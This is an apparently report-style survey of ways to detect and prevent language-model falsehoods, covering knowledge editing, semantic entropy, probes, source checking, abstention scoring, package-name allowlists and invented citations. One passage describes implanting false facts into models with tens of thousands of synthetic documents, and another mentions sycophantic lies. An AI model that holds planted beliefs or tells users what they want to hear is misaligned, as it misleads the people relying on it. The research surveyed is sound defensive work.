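Researchers usually check an edit by asking about the fact again. Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". In another test, they taught the model that her mother tongue is *not* English and then asked what it is. A model that had learned what the edit means should not answer "English" in either test. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the answer from the edit after 2,000 edits with MEMIT, one of the nine methods.

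| Dataset | Taught "is", asked "is" | Taught "is", asked "is not" | Taught "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

On three of the four datasets, the edit mostly tied the name to the word "English", whatever the sentence said about them. The last column shows that trying to correct a falsehood by teaching its negation is risky, since the model may learn the falsehood itself. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that all nine methods collapse on all the datasets is too strong for Wiki-Counterfact, where the models rarely gave the edited answer to a negated question. Editing may also not be the only cause of the failures, because even unedited language models have trouble with negation. Seo, Moon and Lim found in *The Impact of Negated Text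 on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) that models struggle to detect hallucinations in negated text.

The edits also did poorly in a true-or-false test. After MEMIT edits, another model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the new answer to 93.4% of the Multi-Counterfact questions but judged only 37.3% of the same facts true when they appeared as statements.

A thorough edit should also change the answers to related questions. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns that Keir Starmer has replaced Rishi Sunak as British prime minister. The model should then also change its answer about who the prime minister's spouse is. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) improved accuracy on such two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, a relative improvement of 96%, by storing each edit in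 several layers. Accuracy therefore rose from about 16% to about 32%, so most of the answers were still wrong.

Slocum and colleagues compared editing with two other ways of giving a model a false fact. They wrote instructions that presented the fact convincingly, and fine-tuned the model on about 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat it as true. One of their 24 false facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then gave the model tasks in which the fact matters only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

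Editing mostly failed these tests. Instructions and documents usually succeeded, except with facts that contradict basic science or history. In another test, a second model argued against the false fact over four turns. The model that had learned it from instructions often dropped the claim, while the model that had learned it from documents usually defended it. A classifier using the model's internal activity could still distinguish most of the implanted facts from true ones, but not the most plausible ones.

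Training can therefore change what a model treats as true, but the training that succeeded used tens of thousands of varied documents for one fact. Immunization pairs each claim with a correction derived from a fact-check, and in the main experiments the model was trained on the data three times. That may be enough when the correction agrees with what the model has already learned, as it does for many old myths. For a new rumour, the model has learned less that supports the correction, and it may learn to reject the claim without applying the correction in other contexts.

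Corrections in a model's instructions take much less work, and the operator can delete one as easily as an entry in a filter, but users can more easily argue the model out of them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to adopt facts listed in their instructions. This worked better than instructions alone, but the models abandoned the facts more easily under repeated objections than models that had learned them from documents. An operator who relies on instructions should therefore test whether the model keeps to its correction when a user insists that cold tea works.

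## Can falsehoods be caught by how the model produces them?

Some safeguards against falsehoods work without a list of known ones, just as behavioural detection of malware does. An operator can look for signs that an answer is a guess, or check it against other sources. A developer can also train the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

| Method | Catches best | Often misses | Extra work for each answer |
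|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | guesses that change from one attempt to the next | errors the model repeats consistently | about ten more answers, and a comparison of their meanings |
| Probes | invented names, dates and citations | false connections between real things | almost none |
| Checking against sources | claims that published sources contradict | new rumours and unpublished facts | several searches and a verdict for each claim |
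| Training to abstain | guesses about facts the model never learned | errors the model makes with confidence | none |

### Asking the same question ten times

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, the disagreement alone showed that at least two were wrong. *Semantic entropy* measures this kind of disagreement. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it to find *confabulations*, their word for false answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used to choose each word. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

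The operator first puts the same question to the model several times. Another language model then sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. If P(c) is the probability of meaning c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

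where the sum covers all the groups. The operator can calculate P(c) from the model's own probabilities or simply use each group's share of the answers. The simpler version works about as well and doesn't require access to the model's internals. The table shows it for four questions, with invented counts.

| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Which country's national music is fado? | 10 × Portugal | 0 |
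| What is the target of sotorasib? | 7 × G12C, 3 × G12D | −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61 |
| When is Kalai's birthday? | ten different dates | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 |
| What happens if you smash a mirror? | 10 × seven years of bad luck | 0 |

The operator then sets a threshold above which the system withholds the answer or adds a warning. Any threshold that lets through the answer about fado will also let through the superstition about mirrors.

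Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six models on five sets of questions, using ten answers per question. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which counts every wording as a different answer, scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers scored 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. All six models date from 2023, so the scores may differ for current models.

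The sorting step can make mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The answers agree, but the year doesn't imply the exact date, so the method put the two versions in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

Long answers take more computation to check. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into separate claims, had a language model write questions that each claim might answer, and generated three new answers to every question. A biography with 20 claims and two questions per claim would require 120 more answers. Even checking the answer to a short question requires generating about ten times as much text as usual and making 9 to 45 comparisons of meaning, depending on how many of the answers agree.

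The researchers say that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. Varying the question probably wouldn't help much either, since paraphrasing the TruthfulQA questions hardly changed the models' scores. Measuring disagreement would also have missed some fabrications, such as the invented software packages that reappeared in all ten of Spracklen and colleagues' repeat runs.

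### A small classifier inside the model

As a model generates text, each layer turns every token into a vector of numbers, the model's internal activity at that point. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses this vector to estimate whether the model is producing something false. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the vector for one token, p is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a falsehood, and training on labelled examples determines the weights w and the constant b. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) explains why such a simple formula can be enough. The average vector for false statements differs from the average for true ones, and most of the usable information lies along the line between these two averages.

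In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. They asked models for long answers full of specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet, which could search the web, then labelled each entity as supported or not. The researchers used these labels to train linear probes and a stronger kind of probe that also adds a small number of trainable parameters to the model. The table shows the AUC for Llama-3.3-70B and, in brackets, the share of falsehoods each method caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct items.

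| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

The training data contained no examples from the medical or mathematics tests, so these results are good evidence of learned generalization. The mathematics result is more surprising because a wrong solution usually contains no invented name or date. Transfer from short answers to long ones was weaker. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

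Running a probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to calculate the vectors anyway. The probe can flag a false name as soon as the model writes it. Most of the effort goes into labelling the training examples.

The main problem is false positives. If an answer contains 20 correct entities and the probe has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, if the mistakes are independent. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a probe's score got too high and replacing the answer with "I don't know". To reduce hallucinations meaningfully, they had to lose about half of the correct answers, and they concluded that the probes were not reliable enough for commercial use.

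A probe for entities can also miss a false connection between real things. "Cold tea cures colour blindness" contains no invented entities, unlike the version with Hartmann's trial in Oslo. Finding an error also doesn't provide a way to correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) points out that there is little evidence that the patterns probes detect cause hallucinations, so changing those patterns may not make the answer true.

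### Using a probe on another model or another task

A company that rents access to a model usually can't see its internal activity, but it can run the finished answer through an openly available model that has a probe. Obeso and colleagues found that this lowered the AUC by only about 0.02 to 0.04, although running the second model takes extra compute. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model hasn't learned some of the facts that a larger one states correctly. Checking a leading model's output this way may therefore require another very capable model.

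Moving the probe itself to a different model works much less well. *CHORD* (2026) reports that ordinary trained detectors performed near chance on families of models they had not seen. This doesn't contradict the previous result, because Obeso and colleagues always used a probe with the model it was trained on. Two models' vectors can represent the same information in different ways, so a probe's weights may be useless in another model. In *CHORD*'s tests with the same model but a different set of questions, ordinary detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68, and the paper's own more complex method scored 0.78.

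How well detection works also depends on the task. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared 22 detection methods on 12 models and six collections of text. On one collection, HaluBench, two kinds of probe trained on labelled examples averaged an AUC of 0.88. Methods that need no labels did little better than chance, including a low-compute substitute for semantic entropy that estimates it from internal activity. On RAGTruth, none of the methods did significantly better than chance. RAGTruth contains answers based on documents supplied to the model, so an error can be a statement that the documents don't support. Such a statement may agree with everything the model learned in training, which could explain why the model's internal activity doesn't reveal the error.

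Trained detectors can also miscount errors. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that a detector fine-tuned on text with few hallucinations reported too few on other text, while one trained on text with many reported too many. The operator therefore has to set the detector's threshold using its own model's answers, as with a matcher.

### Do probes detect truth or familiar wording?

Rewording can defeat a blocklist and might also defeat a probe. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models from four families. They took statements from four datasets and added typos or stray punctuation, changed the word order to that of the Star Wars character Yoda, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They then measured how well three methods could still separate true statements from false ones. Two of the methods were probes, and the third asked the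 model whether the statement was true.

On simple true-or-false statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B before any changes. The AUC fell as the text became less like the model's training data, which the researchers estimated from how low a probability the model assigned to the text. The decline was about as steep for questions that the model normally answered correctly as for the full set. It varied a lot between models, with Gemma-3 4B hardly affected and Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, affected most.

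Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each kind of altered text, so unfamiliar examples alone do not explain the failures. They conclude that the model's own representation of truth depends on familiar wording. Negation was an exception, as probes trained and tested on negated statements worked as well as before.

Typos and Yoda's word order rarely appear in a model's answers, so those results matter less for a monitor that checks what a model writes. The researchers acknowledge that some of their changes were artificial and that natural paraphrases are hard to generate automatically. The translations are a more practical concern, because they reduced the AUC sharply even though the model didn't assign the text a low probability. Errors in the machine translations may explain some of that decline.

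*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reported more encouraging results in medicine. Changing how formal or technical the questions sounded left the difference between true and false largely intact. But negation broke the probes, and so did a change of dataset, even when both datasets consisted of exam questions.

Other work suggests that the information often survives when a probe fails. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes did badly on answers from a different dataset, especially long ones, but new probes trained on that dataset performed well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites research in which a change of style alone reduced probes' accuracy to chance. It also cites research suggesting that a new context rotates and stretches the difference between the model's representations of true and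 false statements without destroying it. These findings are compatible with those of Haller and colleagues if ordinary changes of subject or style change how the model represents the information, while typos and translation also weaken it.

An operator can retrain a probe to find information that has moved, but first has to notice that the old probe has stopped working. A small change in wording can be enough to make a probe fail. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, the detectors failed on paraphrased questions even when the paraphrase only replaced individual words. That study used models fine-tuned to give wrong answers, so ordinary models may be less sensitive to such changes.

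Probes can get true and false backwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements and tested them on negated versions. In some early layers, the AUC fell to about 0, meaning the probes ranked nearly every false statement as more truthful than the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, so whether a probe works can depend on which layer it uses.

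Still, probes can detect more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a well-known result by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another and tested them on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. A classifier given only the wording was right 49% of the time, compared with 97% for the probes. The probes' accuracy also depended on the variety of the training examples. When trained only on "larger than" statements, the probe for the smaller of two models classified just 7% of the "smaller than" statements correctly.

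*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also supports training on varied examples. Probes trained on one of five types of true and false statements worked well on the other four, but failed to detect *sycophantic* lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the types together did well on every test, including the one for sycophantic lies. An operator can therefore improve a probe by adding examples of each kind of falsehood. Someone has to identify those kinds, but doesn't have to list every false claim.

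### Checking each claim against other sources

Automatic fact-checking systems such as SAFE and FActScore split a model's answer into separate claims, search for outside evidence on each one, and use a language model to judge whether the evidence supports it. They can catch a misconception that the model repeats every time, because the check doesn't depend on the model's confidence. They can also catch the invented trial in Oslo, since a search should find no trace of it.

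Such systems use the most computation for each answer. Obeso and colleagues point out that a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and further calls to a language model. If each claim took three searches and one verdict, an answer with 30 claims would require 90 searches and 30 verdicts. Users would have to wait for the check to finish or read the answer before it did.

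The verdicts are not always right either. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label their training data. To test it, they reworded 100 Wikipedia passages and inserted errors. It found 729 of the 904 errors, or 80.6%, but also flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged. In a separate sample of 50 entities from models' answers, a person agreed with 84% of its labels.

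*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this kind of checking depends heavily on what the source of evidence covers. A search may find nothing about an obscure fact. When Obeso and colleagues prepared their training data, they counted entities with insufficient evidence as hallucinated. That is cautious, but a filter with the same rule would block many true statements about little-known people. The opposite problem arises with a new rumour, when a search may find many pages that repeat it and none that refute it.

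An operator can check fewer entities by using a probe to select them. Suppose a model's answers contain 100 entities, 10 of them invented. If the probe flags 70% of the invented entities and 10% of the real ones, the operator would check 16 entities instead of 100.

| Method | Entities checked by search | Invented entities caught | Correct entities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for everything | 100 | 8 | 14 |
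| Search only for what the probe flags | 16 | 6 | 1 |

The figures for the checker come from the Wikipedia test and assume that the probe and the checker make independent mistakes. If the probe learned from the checker's labels, as in the experiments by Obeso and colleagues, it may repeat some of the checker's mistakes. The combination would then have more false positives than the table shows.

### Training a model to say that it doesn't know

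Detectors look for guesses after the model has started to make them. Developers can also train the model to guess less by asking it questions with known answers and rewarding it under a scoring rule like the one Kalai and colleagues propose. Under such a rule, admitting ignorance scores higher on average than a guess that is unlikely to be right, so training makes the model more likely to admit ignorance.

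The *AA-Omniscience* test scores models by such a rule, with the confidence level at 50%, so a wrong answer loses 1 point. It covers six fields, including law, health and software engineering, and the models can't search for the answers. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) quotes one question, which asks for the year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The instructions tell the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

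Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate differs from the share of all answers that are wrong, which also depends on how much the model knows. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

The table combines the figures on that page with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The approximate figures follow from the definitions. The last column shows what the same answers would score if each wrong answer lost 9 points, the penalty for a confidence level of 90%.

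| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with a 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 | about −30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 | about 30 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score because it answers the most questions correctly, even though it guesses on more than half of the rest. Gemini 4 Argon answers far fewer correctly but rarely guesses, and it would come first under the stricter rule. The comparison is rough, because a model might guess less if the instructions mentioned a larger penalty. But it suggests that a service that gives drug doses may need a different model from the one that is best for a trivia game.

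OpenAI's latest models also guess often. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis measured hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The earlier GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50% in October. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers in total, because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left on which to guess.

Models can learn to guess less without losing knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate on the previous edition of the test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's Argon had a rate of only 15% on that edition, but gave 5 percentage points fewer right answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These scores do not show which training methods produced the changes.

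Small models can abstain too. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic and English models, finds that those models, whatever their size, usually abstain when they can't answer a factual question correctly, at least when they reason at length first. Most of the openly available models in its comparison, and two of the three leading commercial ones, nearly always guessed instead. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest hallucination rates on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 8%, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model can answer many questions correctly.

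A model can also abstain too often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested how well models could describe people, places and other subjects. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both got 38.8% right, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. Three other models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half of the questions or more. The researchers recommend that a model tell users where to find reliable information when it abstains.

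Abstention training has little effect on misconceptions the model is confident about. A model that gives a popular myth a 95% probability of being true will still state it when a wrong answer loses 9 points, because that penalty only discourages answers the model considers less than 90% likely to be true. The most direct remedy is to include the myth in the training questions, which requires someone to list it first.

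## When is it better to list what is true?

An *allowlist* lets through only what is on it, so nobody has to know the bad items in advance. This works well when someone can list every valid item, as with the names of software packages. It works less well for citations, and nobody could write a complete list of true ordinary statements.

### Thirty programs and 75,000 viruses

Marcus Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) argues for allowlists in security. One of the six ideas is "Enumerating Badness", or listing everything bad to block it. A typical antivirus program at the time could detect more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. Allowing only those 30 to run would stop all 75,000 viruses and the hundreds of new threats that appeared every month.

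Ranum had used the same approach to protect a banking website. The site's equipment compared each request with a complete list of correctly formed web addresses and sent any that didn't match to a separate, locked-down server, so it didn't have to recognise attacks.

Ranum compares all the viruses in the world with the programs on one computer. The world has far more than 30 legitimate programs, so a single allowlist for everyone would also be very long. His argument works because each owner has to list only the programs they use.

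### What allowlists require of an organisation

*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) explains how organisations apply this idea to software. Before a program runs, the computer checks whether it is on the list of approved programs. A file name is weak evidence because an attacker can give malware an approved program's name. A *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents, is much stronger evidence because any change to the file changes the hash.

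That strength also creates work because every software update changes the hash, so an approved program may stop working until someone adds the new one. If nobody removes the old hash, an outdated version with known weaknesses can still run. An organisation can save effort by approving everything from a trusted publisher, but this also approves programs it may not want. The guide recommends allowlists mainly for centrally managed computers that always run the same programs, and warns that they need dedicated staff.

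According to the guide, allowlisting can be much more effective than antivirus software at stopping unknown malware. The Australian Signals Directorate is responsible for Australia's cyber security, and its *Australian Government Top Four Mitigation* states that four measures, including allowlisting, would together have mitigated at least 85% of the intrusions the agency dealt with in 2011. The figure doesn't show how much allowlisting would have achieved alone.

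Many organisations still find allowlisting hard. The Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) reports the share of government bodies that reached at least level 2 for application control, on a scale from 0 to 3. That share fell from 57% in 2022–23 to 36% a year later, then rose to 48%. It fell because the agency had made level 2 stricter, requiring organisations to review their rules every year and add a blocklist recommended by Microsoft. The agency explains in its guidance that the blocklist is necessary because attackers can misuse Microsoft programs that most allowlists approve by default.

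### How PackMonitor rules out invented package names

Package names suit an allowlist because a public registry records all of them. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents a coding model from putting an unregistered name in an installation command. The system used the 706,618 names then on PyPI, Python's package registry.

A *parser*, a program that analyses the structure of text, follows the model's answer as the model writes it. It ignores explanations and ordinary code. When the model writes "pip install" in a block of code, the parser switches on the restriction until the end of the line.

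The restriction uses a *finite automaton*, which works like a map of all the valid names. Each point on the map represents the letters written so far, and each path from it adds a letter that could come next. If the letters so far are "te", there is a path for "a" only if some name on the list starts with "tea". The map also marks the points where a name is complete.

A language model writes tokens, which often contain several letters, so PackMonitor spells out each possible next token and follows its letters through the automaton. If the path breaks off, that token cannot lead to a real name. The model gives each token v a score ℓ(v), called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

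P(v) = e^ℓ(v) / Σ e^ℓ(u)

where the sum covers every token u in the vocabulary. PackMonitor sets the logit of each forbidden token to −∞, which makes its probability exactly zero. The probabilities of the other tokens rise in proportion until they add up to 100%.

Suppose the list contains only "tea", "teapot", "teatime" and "milk", and the model is about to recommend a non-existent package called "teacup". The probabilities in the table are invented.

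| Name so far | Model's probabilities | Tokens that can lead to a real name | Probabilities with PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | tea 80%, cup 15%, milk 5% | tea, milk | tea 94%, milk 6% |
| tea | cup 60%, pot 20%, time 10%, end 10% | pot, time, end | pot 50%, time 25%, end 25% |
| teapot | end 70%, s 30% | end | end 100% |

"End" stands for a space or a line break, which PackMonitor allows only after a complete name. The model first picks "tea". Its most likely next token is "cup", but no name on the list starts with "teacup", so it picks "pot" instead. It then has to stop, because "teapots" is not on the list either.

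The restriction works one token at a time. By the time it rules out "cup", the model has already written "tea", perhaps only because "teacup" was the most likely name. The model then has to finish with a real package name that starts with "tea", whether or not that package suits the task.

### No invented names on five models

The researchers tested PackMonitor on five openly available models from 2023 and 2024, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared it with two methods that also need no training. One adds real package names to the model's instructions, and the other has the model check and correct its own answer. The table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist.

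| Model | No safeguard | Real names in instructions | Self-check | PackMonitor | Time with PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 0% | 1.13 times as long |
| CodeLlama | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 0% | 1.24 times as long |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 0% | 1.07 times as long |
| Llama-3 | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 0% | 1.28 times as long |
| Llama-3.1 | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 0% | 1.08 times as long |

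Fine-tuning also did not eliminate invented names. On a different set of tasks, it reduced the rate of invented names from 16.14% to 2.66% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 26.28% to 10.27% for CodeLlama, while PackMonitor again reduced both to zero. Fine-tuning damaged the models' other abilities as well. DeepSeek-Coder's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, fell from 72.6% to 45.7%, and CodeLlama's fell from 18.3% to 4.3%. With PackMonitor, all five models scored the same as before.

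Two of these results follow almost directly from the design. PackMonitor allows only names that PyPI lists, and a name counts as invented if PyPI doesn't list it, so any rate above zero would have meant a fault in the software. HumanEval asks for functions, not installation commands, so the restriction should never switch on. The tests still show that the parser recognised the commands reliably and didn't interfere with other code.

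A long list is hardly an obstacle. Building the automaton for PyPI took 4.4 seconds, but the operator can save it and load it in less than a tenth of a second. A list of 3 million names took a quarter of a second to load. Without a saved copy, the models took 2.8 to 6.2 times as long to answer as they did with no safeguard.

### A real package can still be the wrong one

The paper gives the example of a model that recommends "google-protobuf", which is not on PyPI, when the real package is called "protobuf". With PackMonitor, a model that has already written "google" might recommend another package whose name starts with that word. The researchers did not measure how often the substitutes suited the task. CodeLlama named 1,514 packages with PackMonitor and 1,004 without it, so the restriction did change what that model recommended.

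A real package can also be malicious. If an attacker registers a name that models often invent, PyPI will list it, and PackMonitor will treat it as valid after the next update of its list. Updating the list less often reduces this risk but blocks more new legitimate packages. PackMonitor also accepts custom lists, so a company could allow only packages it has examined. Even then, checking only the name is weak protection. The Australian Signals Directorate considers package names unsuitable for controlling applications because they are easy to change, and recommends methods such as cryptographic hashes.

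PackMonitor checks only installation commands. A model can still recommend an invented package in its explanation or import it in its code, and a programmer may then type the installation command by hand.

The method also requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, which customers who rent access to a model usually lack. They can instead compare the finished command with the same list and reject any name that isn't on it. This prevents the same installations and also shows the programmer that something is wrong, whereas PackMonitor replaces the name without warning.

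### Invented citations in papers and court filings

Libraries, publishers and courts keep records of what they publish, so a citation is also easier to check than most statements. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Some real references never match a record, for instance because of a typing error, so the researchers measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before language models were widely used. They estimated that the four collections they studied would gain 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

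Human reviewers miss many invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed biology papers from first draft to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 invented citations in 53 papers that a leading AI conference accepted after three to five experts had reviewed each one.

Lawyers have the same problem. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI had made up. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, according to the legal software company Vaquill. The database includes only cases that someone noticed and Charlotin found.

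### Looking up a reference

An automatic checker can compare each reference with registries of scholarly works, such as Crossref and OpenAlex. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such tools on 104 references. They had checked the references by hand and found that 33 were invented or had serious errors.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
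|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools' mistakes came partly from misreading PDF files and partly from gaps in the registries. These mistakes would matter even more in ordinary use, where invented references are much rarer. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in recent biomedical papers are invented. At that rate, and with RefChecker's error rates from this small test, only about 1 in 200 flagged references would be invented.

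Such mistakes can also distort research on the problem. In January 2026, İlter's audit of 50 survey papers on language models reported that 17.0% of their citations led to no existing work. The new version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrected the result in November, using references from the papers' source files instead of PDFs. It found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The first audit was wrong partly because its software treated text after an identifier as part of the identifier, which made real identifiers look invented.

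Nine of the 13 invented references combined parts of real ones. One had the correct identifier of a real paper called "Self-Refine", but the authors were invented and the title included the extra words "with GPT-4". A checker that only looked up the identifier would have accepted it. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, OpenAI's GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 citations. It gave 33 of them a DOI, the standard identifier for a publication, and 21 of these DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A checker therefore has to compare the title, authors and identifier with the same record.

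Copying a bibliographic record is safer than letting the model write it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three leading models with web search for the bibliographic details of 931 papers. Only 50.9% of the entries were completely correct. The researchers then fetched records from registries and had the models revise their entries to match, which raised the share to 78.3%. The benefit may be smaller than this suggests, because the researchers also used the retrieval tool to help build their answer key.

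A correct reference can still be misleading if the cited work doesn't support the claim. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one American state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they name "exist and are accurately cited". A list of cases is enough to check whether a case exists. But Riana Pfefferkorn notes that Charlotin's database also includes false quotations, misrepresented cases and cases that a later court had overturned. Checking a quotation requires the full text of the judgment, and checking whether a lawyer has misrepresented a case requires someone who understands it.

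Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinate in 17% to 33% of cases, according to research cited by UNC Law Library. Unlike PackMonitor, these tools don't force the model to stay within the documents they give it.

### Why nobody can list every true statement

A package name is valid because PyPI lists it, so a name missing from PyPI is invalid by definition. No organisation can decide in this way which statements in general are true. A true statement can be missing from any list because nobody has written it down or because it only recently became true.

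Even a small set of facts implies a huge number of true statements. The birth dates of 1,000 people, all born on different days, imply 499,500 true statements about which of two people is older, and each can be worded in many ways. A program could compute these comparisons from the dates instead of storing them, but only if its designers had expected such questions.

Limiting a model to valid words or dates would not help either. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong answers about Kalai's birthday were all real dates, so an allowlist of dates would have accepted them. The list would have to pair each person with their birthday.

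An allowlist of statements would also need a matcher. If the matcher failed to recognise a new wording of a listed statement, an allowlist would block a true statement, whereas a blocklist would let a false one through. Suppose an answer makes ten true claims, all on the allowlist, and the matcher has a 95% chance of recognising each. If its mistakes are independent, the whole answer has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of passing.

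An allowlist can work for statements if the subject is narrow and one organisation has all the answers. A bank can store its branches' opening hours in a database and have its chatbot copy them from there, replying "I don't know" to every other question. Kalai and colleagues describe this kind of program as free of hallucinations, though it will still give the wrong hours if the database contains errors.

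An open-ended claim may be true even if a search finds no evidence for it, but a package missing from PyPI's current list doesn't exist on PyPI.
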